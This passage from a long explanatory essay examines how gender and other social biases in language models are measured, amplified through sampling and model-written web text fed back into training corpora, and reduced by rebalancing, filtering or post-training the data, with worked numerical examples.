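Only the Google DeepMind experiment varied the amount of data while holding the mix fixed, and it found that bias persisted. The studies of model size cannot establish how more data affects bias, and their results conflict on the effect of model size.

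### How the choice of test can reverse a trend

Part of the conflict comes from whether bias is measured as a share of all questions or only of those on which a model guesses. Suppose a small and a large model each answer 100 ambiguous questions whose correct answer is "unknown". The small model guesses on 40 and follows the stereotype in 24 of those guesses (60%). The large model guesses on only 10 but follows the stereotype in 9 (90%).

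| Measure | Small model | Large model | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers | 24 | 9 | Down |
| Stereotyped share of guesses | 60% | 90% | Up |
| Stereotyped minus opposite answers | 8 | 8 | Flat |

A researcher could truthfully report that bias fell, rose or stayed the same, depending on the measure. The number of stereotyped answers matters most to someone who will use the model with an "unknown" option. The share of guesses that are stereotyped is a better indication of what the model has learned. Paxton and colleagues mention a 2022 study of gender with similarly mixed results, in which larger models performed better on the task but showed stronger stereotypes.

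A model can also score well by answering "unknown" when it should give an answer. Paxton and colleagues compared ordinary models with compressed versions, which store each parameter less precisely to save memory. Of the 26 compressed versions that gave fewer biased answers than the originals, 20 also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. In the most extreme case, biased answers fell by 15 percentage points and unjustified "unknown" answers rose by 16. Comparisons with very small models are also hard to interpret. The smallest model in the study was right 32% of the time on questions with three options, no better than guessing, so its bias score is weak evidence of what it had learned.

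How a question presents the groups also matters. Marcuzzi and colleagues rewrote existing tests in two forms: comparative, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James as a math teacher, and isolated, such as whether it should hire Mary. They measured how strongly a model favoured either side, then correlated this with model size. The table gives the results for gender. With 12 models, a correlation below about 0.58 could easily be due to chance.

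| Test | Comparative | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| RedditBias | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| DiscrimEvalGen (who should get a benefit) | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| DecodingTrust (who would say something toxic) | 0.33 | −0.35 |

Including race and religion, 9 of the 15 correlations in the comparative tests were significant, but only 1 of the 15 in the isolated tests was. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that larger models have more latent prejudice, which direct comparison reveals. They may be right, but their measure ignores which group a model favours. On DiscrimEvalGen, which has the strongest correlation, models generally favoured women, so a larger score there means a greater departure from equal treatment but not a stronger traditional stereotype.

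Instructing models to reason step by step also increased their preferences in comparative questions. On RedditBias, one 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a gender gap of 0.75 with the instruction and 0.22 without it, on a scale where 1 means it always favours the same side. Larger models tend to reason better, so the trend with model size may be steeper when models are told to reason first than when they answer immediately.

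The indirect test that Zhao and colleagues used has a different weakness. The model is given ten names, five typical of white people and five typical of Black people, and must fill the blanks in a sentence such as "___ is good as ___ is bad". The answer counts as stereotyped if a white name goes with "good" and a Black name with "bad". A model that picked two different names at random would give a stereotyped answer 5/10 × 5/9, or 28%, of the time. A model that always used one name from each group, as the sentence's contrast suggests, would do so 50% of the time without any racial preference. Some of the rise with model size could therefore come from handling the task better. This cannot explain the whole result, because the average score across all the stereotypes reached 72% in the largest model. The same model openly agreed with stereotypes only 3% of the time.

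The settings for choosing words at random can affect measured bias more than a large difference in model size. Esiobu and colleagues measured the share of demographic groups for which they could not rule out an above-average rate of negative text. For Meta's OPT models, this share rose from 79% at 1.3 billion parameters to 83% at 175 billion. For a single 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it was 67% or 76% depending on the settings. The OPT results also varied by test, with the share rising by 12 points on prompts taken from Wikipedia and falling by 17 on a set of simple templates. The templates seem to cover only six groups, in which case the 17-point fall reflects a change in just one group.

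The wording of the prompt also affects the results. When Paxton and colleagues worded the same task in five ways, the effect of compression on biased answers had the same direction under all five wordings in only 14 of 50 cases. *Melange* points out that a simple count of the groups a model names can hide bias. If half the questions ask who is good at something and half ask who is bad at it, a model that always follows the stereotype will name each group 50% of the time, as an unbiased model would. When the measure accounted for the direction of the question, the models in that study followed the stereotype in 77% of the answers in which they chose a side.

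These problems are a reason to prefer tests that resemble the intended use. Ali and colleagues suggest measuring negative sentiment in a chatbot and gaps between genders in a program that ranks job applicants. They also cite earlier critics who showed how easily researchers can choose a measure that does not fit the task.

A particular problem for studies of data size is that the training data may include the tests. Marcuzzi and colleagues warn that pretraining corpora increasingly contain published benchmarks. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs have been online since 2020, so a larger, more recent crawl is more likely to include their sentences, as well as papers that discuss which answers are biased. A difference in score between a model trained on a small, old corpus and one trained on a large, new corpus could therefore come partly from exposure to the test.

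## When outputs are more skewed than the data, and return to it

Training pushes a model towards the proportions found in its corpus, yet several studies have found amplification, where the outputs are more skewed than the training data. This skewed text can also end up on the web, where developers collect text for the next corpus.

### Measuring amplification

When the reference is an even split, a common formula is

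amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Here G is the percentage of women in the outputs for an occupation and T is the percentage in the training data. Some studies use the simpler difference G − T, which shows whether the percentage rose or fell but not whether it moved towards or away from balance.

| Women in data | Women in outputs | Change in distance from 50% | G − T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | +15 | −15 |
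| 80% | 90% | +10 | +10 |
| 25% | 45% | −20 | +20 |
| 25% | 75% | 0 | +50 |

In the third row, the outputs are more balanced than the data, but a researcher who treats every positive G − T as amplification would report that bias had grown. In the last row, the skew has reversed, but the distance formula shows no change.

### How word choice stretches a skew

Once a model has given each possible next token a probability, a separate step picks one. Drawing tokens in proportion to their probabilities would reproduce a learned 70/30 split. Developers often favour the likelier tokens instead, because unlikely ones can derail a text. The usual control is a number called the temperature, T:

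new probability of a token = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, and "he" gets 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. The table covers only cases where the next word is either "he" or "she".

| Learned share of "he" | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|
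| 50% | 50% | 50% | a tie |
| 55% | 57% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Two other settings discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and if that number is 40, both pronouns will nearly always be among them. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total. If that total is 0.9, a 70/30 split between "he" and "she" stays the same, but a 92/8 split becomes all "he".

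The effect of temperature also depends on how the skew varies between contexts. In the earlier example of old novels at 90% and trade magazines at 50%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share in old novels to 99% and leaves trade magazines at 50%. The average is about 74%, compared with 84% if every context had started at 70%.

None of this depends on the size of the corpus. The increase from 70% to 77% happens after training, and anyone running the model can undo it by raising the temperature to 1.

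### Gender and jobs, from Dolma to OLMo

Thaler and colleagues also compared their counts from Dolma with the outputs of OLMo 7B, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of the corpus. For each of the 220 occupations, they wrote 23 prompts that did not mention gender, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and collected 50 responses to each prompt under four sampling settings.

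They repeated this with two post-trained versions of the model. The SFT version was trained on example answers, and the Instruct version was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The three models produced over three million texts. The table shows the average distance from an even split, where 0.5 would mean every occupation was entirely male or entirely female.

| Text | Average score |
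|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 |
| OLMo 7B base | 0.35 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 |

A rise from 0.25 to 0.35 is like a move from a 75/25 split to an 85/15 split. The base model scored higher than Dolma in 21 of 22 job sectors. The score rose from 0.27 in Dolma to 0.40 in the model for installation and repair, and from 0.21 to 0.35 for farming, fishing and forestry. The exception was personal care, where it fell from 0.08 to 0.02.

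The Instruct version has the same score as Dolma, but its skew is different because it over-represented women in most occupations. Healthcare support, which is almost evenly split in Dolma, scored 0.37. Men's jobs still had fewer women than other jobs, so the ranking of occupations by share of women stayed partly the same even though the overall share changed a lot.

The post-training data do not fully explain that change. In the example answers, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male, so a model that matched that overall share would still lean male. The preferred answers had a male skew of 12.8%, compared with 20.4% for the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that training against the rejected answers may have pushed the model towards women.

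Temperature would explain only about 2 points of the 10-point rise in the base model's score. Only one of the four settings lowered the temperature, to 0.7, which would turn a 75/25 split into about 83/17 and add 2 points when averaged over the four settings. Thaler and colleagues also found that sampling settings and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because occupations differ so much from each other. If their shares of women have a standard deviation of 20 points, an 8-point drop in one of the four settings would explain only about 3% of the variation.

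More seriously, the study counted the corpus and the outputs differently. In Dolma, it counted gendered words in sentences that contained the job title. For the outputs, it classified each whole text as male or female and discarded any text with words for both genders or for neither. Suppose every text mentions two people, each independently male with 70% probability. Then 49% of texts are all male, 9% are all female and 42% are mixed. Of the texts that remain after the mixed ones are discarded, 84% are male. That is as much amplification as a temperature of 0.5 would cause, although the model's word choices have not changed.

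The counting rule has no such effect on texts that follow one person throughout, as many responses to these prompts probably do. Still, the rise from 0.25 to 0.35 is not an exact measure of how much the model amplified the skew in its corpus. The comparison between the base and post-trained models is also flawed, because the base model received unfinished sentences and the post-trained models received questions.

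### When prompts do not match the training text

Writers often mention a worker's gender when it is unusual for the job, as in "female mechanic", and leave it out otherwise. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) showed in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* how much this habit can distort a measurement. They studied Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions and was trained on captioned images from the LAION collection. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 random training images whose captions named the job. They then generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used another model to classify the apparent gender of the people shown.

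A model can appear to amplify bias strongly when its prompts differ from its training captions. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated ones. The training figure combined images whose captions stated a gender, where 40% of the engineers were women, with images whose captions did not, where only 10% were. The prompts stated no gender, so the generated images matched the training images with the most similar captions. The two groups of training images differed because captions mentioned gender more often for some people than for others. Among mechanics, for example, captions stated the gender of 68% of the women but only 30% of the men.

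Seshadri and colleagues then repeated the comparison for all the occupations, each time bringing the captions and prompts closer together.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Prompts identical to the captions | 0.68 |
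| Prompts identical to the captions, no gender words | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure understates amplification, because many of those captions stated a gender and the model followed it 98% of the time. The 2.05 figure is a fairer estimate of the amplification that remains when the text matches and the model has to choose the gender. With the original prompts, about two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared under both restrictions, but two of the four prompts still showed a significant amount. "A portrait photo of" a worker still showed 8.72 points, which the study does not explain.

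The same mismatch could affect the comparison between Dolma and OLMo. Every counted Dolma sentence contained a gendered word, while the prompts contained none. Thaler and colleagues did not look separately at sentences that resembled their prompts. The distortion may be smaller in text than in captions, because English pronouns indicate a person's gender even when the writer has no reason to mention it.

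Whatever the explanation, someone who asks Stable Diffusion for an engineer gets a woman only 10% of the time. The explanation matters to a developer, though, because adding pictures captioned "female engineer" would bring the training images closer to an even split without necessarily changing what the model produces for "engineer".

### A loop with fixed proportions

Suppose that human writers always make an occupation 70% male, which is 20 points from an even split, and that every model stretches the gap in its corpus by a fifth. A model trained only on human text then writes "he" 74% of the time. If a share w of the next corpus comes from models, then

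next gap = (1 − w) × 20 + w × 1.2 × current gap

When half of the text comes from models, the gap grows from 20 points to 22, then 23.2, then 23.9. The steps get smaller because the human half of the corpus never changes. The gap settles at

final gap = 20 × (1 − w) / (1 − 1.2w)

| Model-written share of the corpus | Male share of the corpus | Male share of model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 74% |
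| 30% | 72% | 76% |
| 50% | 75% | 80% |
| 70% | 87.5% | 95% |

The feedback loop adds little skew while models write less than a third of the corpus, but its effect grows quickly once they write more than half. When the model-written share passes about 72%, the models write only "he", and the only references to women in the corpus come from human text.

The results depend on how much models stretch gaps. If the rise from 0.25 to 0.35 in OLMo were entirely real, models would stretch gaps by two-fifths, and a corpus that was half model-written would settle at 83% instead of 75%. If models reproduced their corpus exactly, the share would stay at 70% however much they wrote. If they wrote about men and women equally often, a corpus that was half model-written would fall to 60%, so model-written text can also dilute a skew.

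The calculation makes other strong assumptions: that every model widens the gap by the same factor, that the model-written share stays constant, and that developers do not filter or rebalance the text. It also assumes that people keep writing as before, although they read what models write and may imitate it.

### Experiments with feedback

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a similar process in which old data stays in the corpus. In each round, the dataset gains m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. If a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, they proved that

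total amplification ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

The proof assumes that δ does not grow with the dataset. In the simple loop, when half of the text comes from models and each model adds 5 points, the text settles at 75% and the models' outputs at 80%. This matches the bound, because (m + k)/m is 2 and outputs can therefore be at most 2 × 5 = 10 points above the human 70%.

Taori and Hashimoto explain why some models have a small δ by describing a set of photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors. Nothing in the pictures distinguishes the nurses from the doctors. A model that always picks the most likely label calls all of them nurses, and those labels then enter the next dataset. A model that labels a random two-thirds of them as nurses mislabels many individuals but preserves the proportions.

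In their largest test of gender bias, models labelled the people and activities in photographs. The researchers started with 20,000 human-labelled images and added 5,000 per round. For activities with a moderate female skew, women made up about 70% of the original labels. The first model predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when models labelled four-fifths of the new images and 95% when they labelled half. Most of the amplification happened before any model-labelled images were added to the training data. Activities with a male skew became more male in the same way.

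Feedback had much less effect in a test where models sorted pictures into ten classes and half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the predicted share of dogs had risen by only 0.8 points when models supplied four-fifths of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. Over the same period, the models became more accurate because the dataset had grown tenfold, even as the feedback made them slightly more biased.

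In the language experiment, GPT-2 models wrote four-fifths of the new sentence endings in each round. Taori and Hashimoto compared nucleus sampling with beam search, which looks for the most probable passage as a whole. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per generated text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

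Toxicity moved in the opposite direction. A classifier rated 23% of the original texts as toxic, but only 14.5% of the first models' outputs. The outputs' rate ended at 14.5% with nucleus sampling and fell to about 11.5% with beam search. A feedback loop carries forward any difference between outputs and data, and here the outputs were less toxic.

### When a group disappears

Repeated training can also remove a group even when the models don't consistently exaggerate the skew in their data. Suppose that each new model learns an occupation's gender split from 100 mentions written by the previous one, and that the split starts at 70% for one gender. Chance typically moves that share by about 4.6 points in the first round. Each error becomes part of the next model's data, so errors accumulate instead of shrinking as they would if an ordinary corpus gained more mentions. After ten rounds, the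 share would typically be about 14 points above or below 70%, and if the process continued, one gender would eventually vanish. The drift would be negligible with a million mentions per round, so rare occupations and small groups are most at risk.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) saw such a disappearance in image models. They trained a series of generators, each on pictures produced by the one before. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the minority gender group eventually fell to 0% of the generated samples. The outcome was hard to predict from the original data. On another set of faces, the pictures deteriorated badly but the balance between groups remained.

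An even mixture of real and generated data slowed the damage greatly. But people whom a system serves badly may stop using it and so stop contributing data. When Wyllie and colleagues simulated this, the real half of the data also became less representative. That undermines the assumption that human text stays representative, although their models were image generators and classifiers, and people can write on the web without using a language model.

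### A test with biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran the closest test on language models in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then had it write new biographies as training text for the next round. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so it wrote about half of the text. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote a whole biography after reading three real ones.

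The main measure compared how often the model recognised the right profession in men's and women's biographies, and a higher score means a larger gap. The researchers also tracked MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. In the table, "continued" means each round trained the previous round's model further, and "restarted" means each round went back to an earlier model.

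| Method after five rounds | Gender gap (13.18 at the start) | MMLU (42.1% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded, continued | 19.38 | 32.1% |
| Few-shot, continued | 13.45 | 24.6% |
| Seeded, restarted | 17.92 | 39.1% |
| Few-shot, restarted | 18.90 | 37.3% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general ability declines. The first round supports this, since the gap rose to between 15.8 and 17.5 under every method while MMLU fell by less than two points. The later rounds are less clear. In the few-shot, continued version, the gap rose to 18.82 and then shrank almost to where it began, but by then the model was guessing on MMLU. It also recognised professions less often, so the gap probably shrank because the model was failing, not because it had become less biased.

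The gap rose from 10.32 to 13.18 when the model trained on the human biographies, before it had processed any synthetic text. On the gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs, the bias score rose by 3.8 points under one method and changed by about 2 points or less under the others. The experiment is good evidence that a model's own text can increase a gender gap, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the model produces the text and how researchers measure the gap.

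The final training rounds used only the latest synthetic biographies, but developers can keep older human text in their training data. Proskurina et al. cite 2024 work by Gerstgrasser et al. and by Kazdan et al. in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced model collapse, the general decline that can follow repeated training on model outputs. That work concerned quality and variety, and social bias may behave differently.

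In the simple loop, keeping old text slows the growth of a skew but does not lower the level at which it settles. If half of all new text comes from models that widen the gap by a fifth, and developers retrain often, a tenfold growth of the corpus moves the male share about 60% of the way from 70% to its settling level of 75%. A continuing supply of new human text limits the skew. Without it, the male share would keep rising toward the maximum, and the same tenfold growth would take it to about 82%.

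### How much of the web models have written

The newest estimate of the model-written share comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), who sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages without English. The overall share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

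Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that about 35% of newly published English websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports the same percentage for pages in a July 2026 crawl that were dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10–15% of pages carry a date. The Next Web (2026) reports that the figure was roughly 10% among all the English pages Pew sampled that month, including older ones.

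Pew's 10% is less than a third of the estimate by Visokay and colleagues for English pages, although both studies sampled Common Crawl in the summer of 2026. Pew reported the share of pages that one detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues adjusted for AI text that detectors miss and human text they wrongly flag, and they excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. These choices probably explain some of the gap, which is large enough that any single figure deserves caution.

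In the simple loop, the male share would settle at 71.3% if 24% of the corpus were model-written, and at 72.2% if 33% were. On these figures, feedback through the web would so far add only a point or two to a 70% male share. If the model-written share of English-only pages kept rising at its recent rate of 10.8 points a year, it would pass 50%, about the level where the loop starts to matter, in early 2028.

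However, model-written text's share of web pages can differ from its share of training tokens. It is most common on obscure sites (27.5% of pages in the least-linked group, 11.6% in the most-linked) and commercial sites (29.5% of .com pages, about 6% of .edu and .gov pages). A developer whose filters favour educational pages may therefore collect much less of it. Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. If all 8 trillion synthetic tokens produced for Trinity Large were used, they would make up nearly half of its 17 trillion training tokens, far more than the web alone would supply.

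The direction of the feedback is also uncertain. Much of the model-written text on the web presumably comes from post-trained assistants rather than base models, and OLMo 7B Instruct wrote about women more often than its corpus did. Text from such assistants would reduce a male skew in the next corpus and might eventually create a female one. Assistants' other tendencies would accumulate too. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment as other pages and were 33% more similar to each other in meaning. They found no significant evidence that the spread of such text had made the web less accurate.

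## Changing the corpus and training the model afterwards

A developer who finds a skew can change the text before training or correct the model afterwards. Either remedy also tests how entrenched the skew is, because a small correction can reduce even a skew that has persisted through trillions of tokens. The cleanest test would apply the same correction to models trained on corpora of different sizes. Researchers have mostly varied the model's size, the mix of text or the stage of training instead, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effect of corpus size.

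### Four ways to change the text

Take the earlier 1,000 sentences about carpenters, 870 of them masculine and 130 feminine. A developer who wants an even split has several options.

| Change to the corpus | Masculine share | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering: delete 740 masculine sentences | 50% | Loses 74% of the text about carpenters |
| Reweighting: count each feminine sentence 6.7 times | 50% | Still only 130 different feminine sentences |
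| Counterfactual text: add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence | 50% | Some copies are odd or false |
| Balanced source: add 3,000 evenly split sentences | 59% | Someone has to find or write them |

Only the balanced source adds anything new about women who are carpenters. The other three rearrange what the corpus already contains.

Counterfactual text reaches exactly 50% because the copies have the opposite skew to the originals. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The researchers collected news sentences that contained one of 60 occupations and a gendered pronoun or name. For a sentence such as "the guy programmed at his computer", they added a copy about a woman at her computer, then continued pretraining the models on both. Trhlik and colleagues' comparison with random duplicates suggests that the reduction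 in bias comes from the swap itself and not just from the extra text.

If the corpus describes male carpenters as strong and female ones as pretty, the swapped copies even out those adjectives. But a swap changes only the words on its list, so a sentence about a carpenter who played football at school and went bald at thirty still suggests a man after its pronouns change. Mechanical swapping also turns true statements about pregnancy or military history into false ones.

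### Swapping pronouns late in pretraining

*Pythia* includes the most direct test of how a language model responds to altered text. The researchers repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) for four models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% (63 billion tokens). Because nothing else differed from the original run, they could attribute any change to the pronouns.

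On WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model links to an occupation, every altered model chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than its unaltered version. The largest model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the opposite one. The gender score on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Performance on LAMBADA, the word-prediction test, hardly changed.

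The effect is larger than one would expect if a model simply averaged its corpus. Suppose 70% of the original pronouns were masculine. Making all the pronouns in the last 7% of the text feminine lowers the masculine share across all the training text to about 65%, which should hardly reverse a preference. The models had already processed the original versions of those passages, since the deduplicated corpus held 207 billion tokens and training ran for 300 billion.

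But each batch pushes the model's current predictions towards the proportions in that batch, and earlier text matters only through how it has already changed the model. A skew therefore persists through further training only if the new text is skewed too. By the same reasoning, the old skew would probably return if the developer went back to ordinary text, though the researchers did not try this.

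The experiment counts against the idea that a skew is harder to change in bigger models, because the intervention had its largest effects in them. It is much less informative about ordinary balancing, because a corpus in which every pronoun is feminine has an extreme skew of its own. That skew may not show up in a bias score. If half the jobs in a test are stereotypically male and half female, a model that always picks "she" will match the stereotype 50% of the time and appear unbiased.

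### When the data improve more than the model

Balancing one word at a time can leave the same skew elsewhere in the text. Serrano, Dodge and Smith studied this in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023), using labelled datasets for two tasks. One task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A single word should not determine the answer, but in the SNLI dataset, 2,368 training examples containing "nobody" had the label "contradiction" and only 13 had any other label. A model can use the word to predict the label without understanding the sentences.

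The researchers searched for a single set of example weights that would make each of thousands of common words about equally associated with every label. For "nobody" alone, an even split over three labels would require the 13 exceptions to carry two-thirds of the weight, so each would count about 364 times as much as an ordinary example.

The table shows the average imbalance between labels before and after reweighting, for single words and a sample of two-word phrases. Zero means no imbalance.

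| Dataset | Single words | Two-word phrases |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |

A fourth dataset, which had little imbalance to begin with, got worse, so they dropped it.

The researchers compared the models' accuracy when a word appeared with its usual label and when it appeared with an unusual one. An unbiased model should do equally well on both. Before reweighting, the chance of seeing such large gaps in an unbiased model was below 10⁻²² for every RoBERTa model trained on SNLI. Afterwards it was around 10⁻¹⁴, which is still very strong evidence of bias. The evidence also weakened but stayed strong for duplicate questions, and it disappeared for QNLI.

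Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because small networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were biased too. Serrano and colleagues suggest that a heavily weighted example still gives the model only one use of a word, while examples with the usual label give it hundreds. Counting 13 sentences hundreds of times each also counts every phrase in them hundreds of times, and the growing imbalance in phrases may bring back the single-word bias.

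They conclude that changing the data may not be enough to reduce bias in language models. This is a stronger conclusion than the results support, since one of the three datasets did respond and the test measures how certain a bias is, not how large it is. The experiment also used task labels, which have no direct counterpart in pretraining text. Still, the lack of variety would affect our carpenter example, where reweighting makes 130 feminine sentences count as much as 870.

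A larger corpus should help with that. A corpus a hundred times the size with the same mix would have 13,000 feminine sentences, from many more writers, and the developer would still need to count each only 6.7 times. The skew would be as large as before but probably easier to correct by reweighting. Nobody seems to have tested this for stereotypes.

### Deleting hostile sentences

Hostility towards a group is harder to count than pronouns because it depends on what a sentence means. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025), Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues built a two-step detector at IBM and ran it on sentences from more than 3 million Common Crawl documents. The first step checks whether one of 97 keywords refers to people, as in "Asian visitors" but not "Asian cuisine". The second classifies the sentence's attitude to the group,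 or regard, as positive, neutral or negative.

Among racial and ethnic groups, white people had the highest share of negative sentences, at just over 20%. The researchers then deleted negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of each group's sentences. For a group starting at 20%, that means removing about 96% of its negative sentences.

| Group and word | How often the word appears with the group, compared with before |
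|---|---|
| "white" and "supremacist" | 19% |
| "white" and "racists" | 18% |
| "arab" and "terrorist" | 46% |
| "arab" and "assaults" | 26% |

Positive associations stayed the same or rose slightly, to as much as 112% of their former level for "arab" with "generosity" and "hospitality". The detector can be more selective than a blocklist. For example, it keeps a sentence about how not every white person is racist, which a blocklist would remove for containing both "white" and "racist".

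Udagawa and colleagues measured the improvement in the corpus but did not train a model on it, so the effect on a model is unknown. Given the reweighting study, the improvement may not carry over in full. The classifier was also trained on labels from the language model Mixtral and may have picked up its biases.

I would worry more about what the deleted sentences contain.

One example in the study is a news report about three white men who made racist comments while assaulting someone. The words most typical of negative sentences about Black people include "cops", "breathe", "shot" and "misconduct", which presumably come from reports of police violence. Deleting those sentences would make the corpus less negative about both groups, but it would also give the model less information about racism.

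### What filtering does to later correction

Filters for harmful text can also remove text about the people they should protect, as the earlier audits of C4 found. The effect on mentions of people is sometimes small. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on Common Crawl samples and counted the named people in the text each one removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, which lowers women's share of all mentions from about 21.5% to 21.2%. A quality filter based on web text removed far more mentions, and a larger proportion of those of men than of women, which raises women's share to nearly 25%. These figures count the people mentioned in the text, not the people who wrote it.

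Filtering may also make a model harder to correct after pretraining. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. A model that cannot recognise abuse may be harder to train to stop producing it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total. As its share grew, the base models wrote more toxic text. The researchers then applied inference-time intervention, which finds a direction in the model's internal states that separates toxic from harmless text, and shifts the states away from the toxic end while the model writes. With this correction,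 toxicity fell as the 4chan share increased, up to a point, and then rose again.

Their explanation is that a model with few examples of a concept stores it in a direction that overlaps with others. They measure the overlap as

entanglement = largest |cosine similarity| between the concept's direction and any other concept's direction

When entanglement is zero, a developer can shift one concept without affecting others, but at 0.8, reducing toxicity also strongly shifts an unrelated concept and damages the model's other abilities. In a toy model that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as its examples became more common. Toxicity was also easier to detect inside the language model trained with 25% 4chan text than inside the one trained on C4 alone.

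So the same text strengthened the skew in the base model and, up to a point, made it easier to remove. In the small network that van der Wal and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, gender bias also became easier to delete as it grew more concentrated. Toxicity may be an unusually favourable case, though, because abusive text is more distinctive than a story with a male carpenter.

The method of filtering also matters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens to keep models from learning a subject such as medicine. Later training to refuse questions on the subject worked better after token-level filtering and worse after document-level filtering. The paper points out that a model can easily tell familiar material from unfamiliar, whereas to judge toxicity it has to distinguish two uses of words it already knows.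 The finding may therefore not extend to prejudice.

### Fixing one stage and leaving the other

Many developers fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further for a particular job. If the job involves decisions about people, it matters whether a correction made before fine-tuning survives it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm to take gender associations out of RoBERTa's word vectors, then fine-tuned the model to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed.

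The algorithm reduced bias in the vectors but barely affected the decisions. The finished classifier recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones, however strongly the researchers applied the algorithm. A version with no pretraining also showed much the same pattern of bias across occupations. The bias seemed to come from the biographies themselves. A 10% rise in the prevalence of women in an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the rate of correct answers for women relative to men.

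Steed and colleagues also tried balancing the biographies, removing some until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, but the pretrained model's biases stayed almost the same. Rebalancing could change the behaviour only of models without pretraining. They suggest this is because equal counts don't change how the biographies are worded. A woman's biography may still describe her work differently from a man's, and a pretrained model already has associations with those descriptions.

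Both stages therefore contribute to the skew, so a test that corrects only one of them can make the bias look fixed when correcting both might reduce it. The results cover one model from 2019 and two classification tasks, while general-purpose assistants go through much more varied post-training.

### Three stages of post-training in Olmo 3

Gadhia and colleagues tracked the gender of workers in Olmo 3's stories from the 7-billion-parameter base model through three stages of post-training. They calculated the odds, meaning the number of stories about women for each story about a man. The odds were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 3.14 times after training with checkable rewards.

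The effect of such a multiplier depends on where an occupation starts. The table applies the three figures to invented starting shares.

| Women in base model's stories | After example answers | After preferences | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.8% | 12.7% | 14.2% |
| 50% | 69.8% | 73.5% | 75.8% |
| 90% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.6% |

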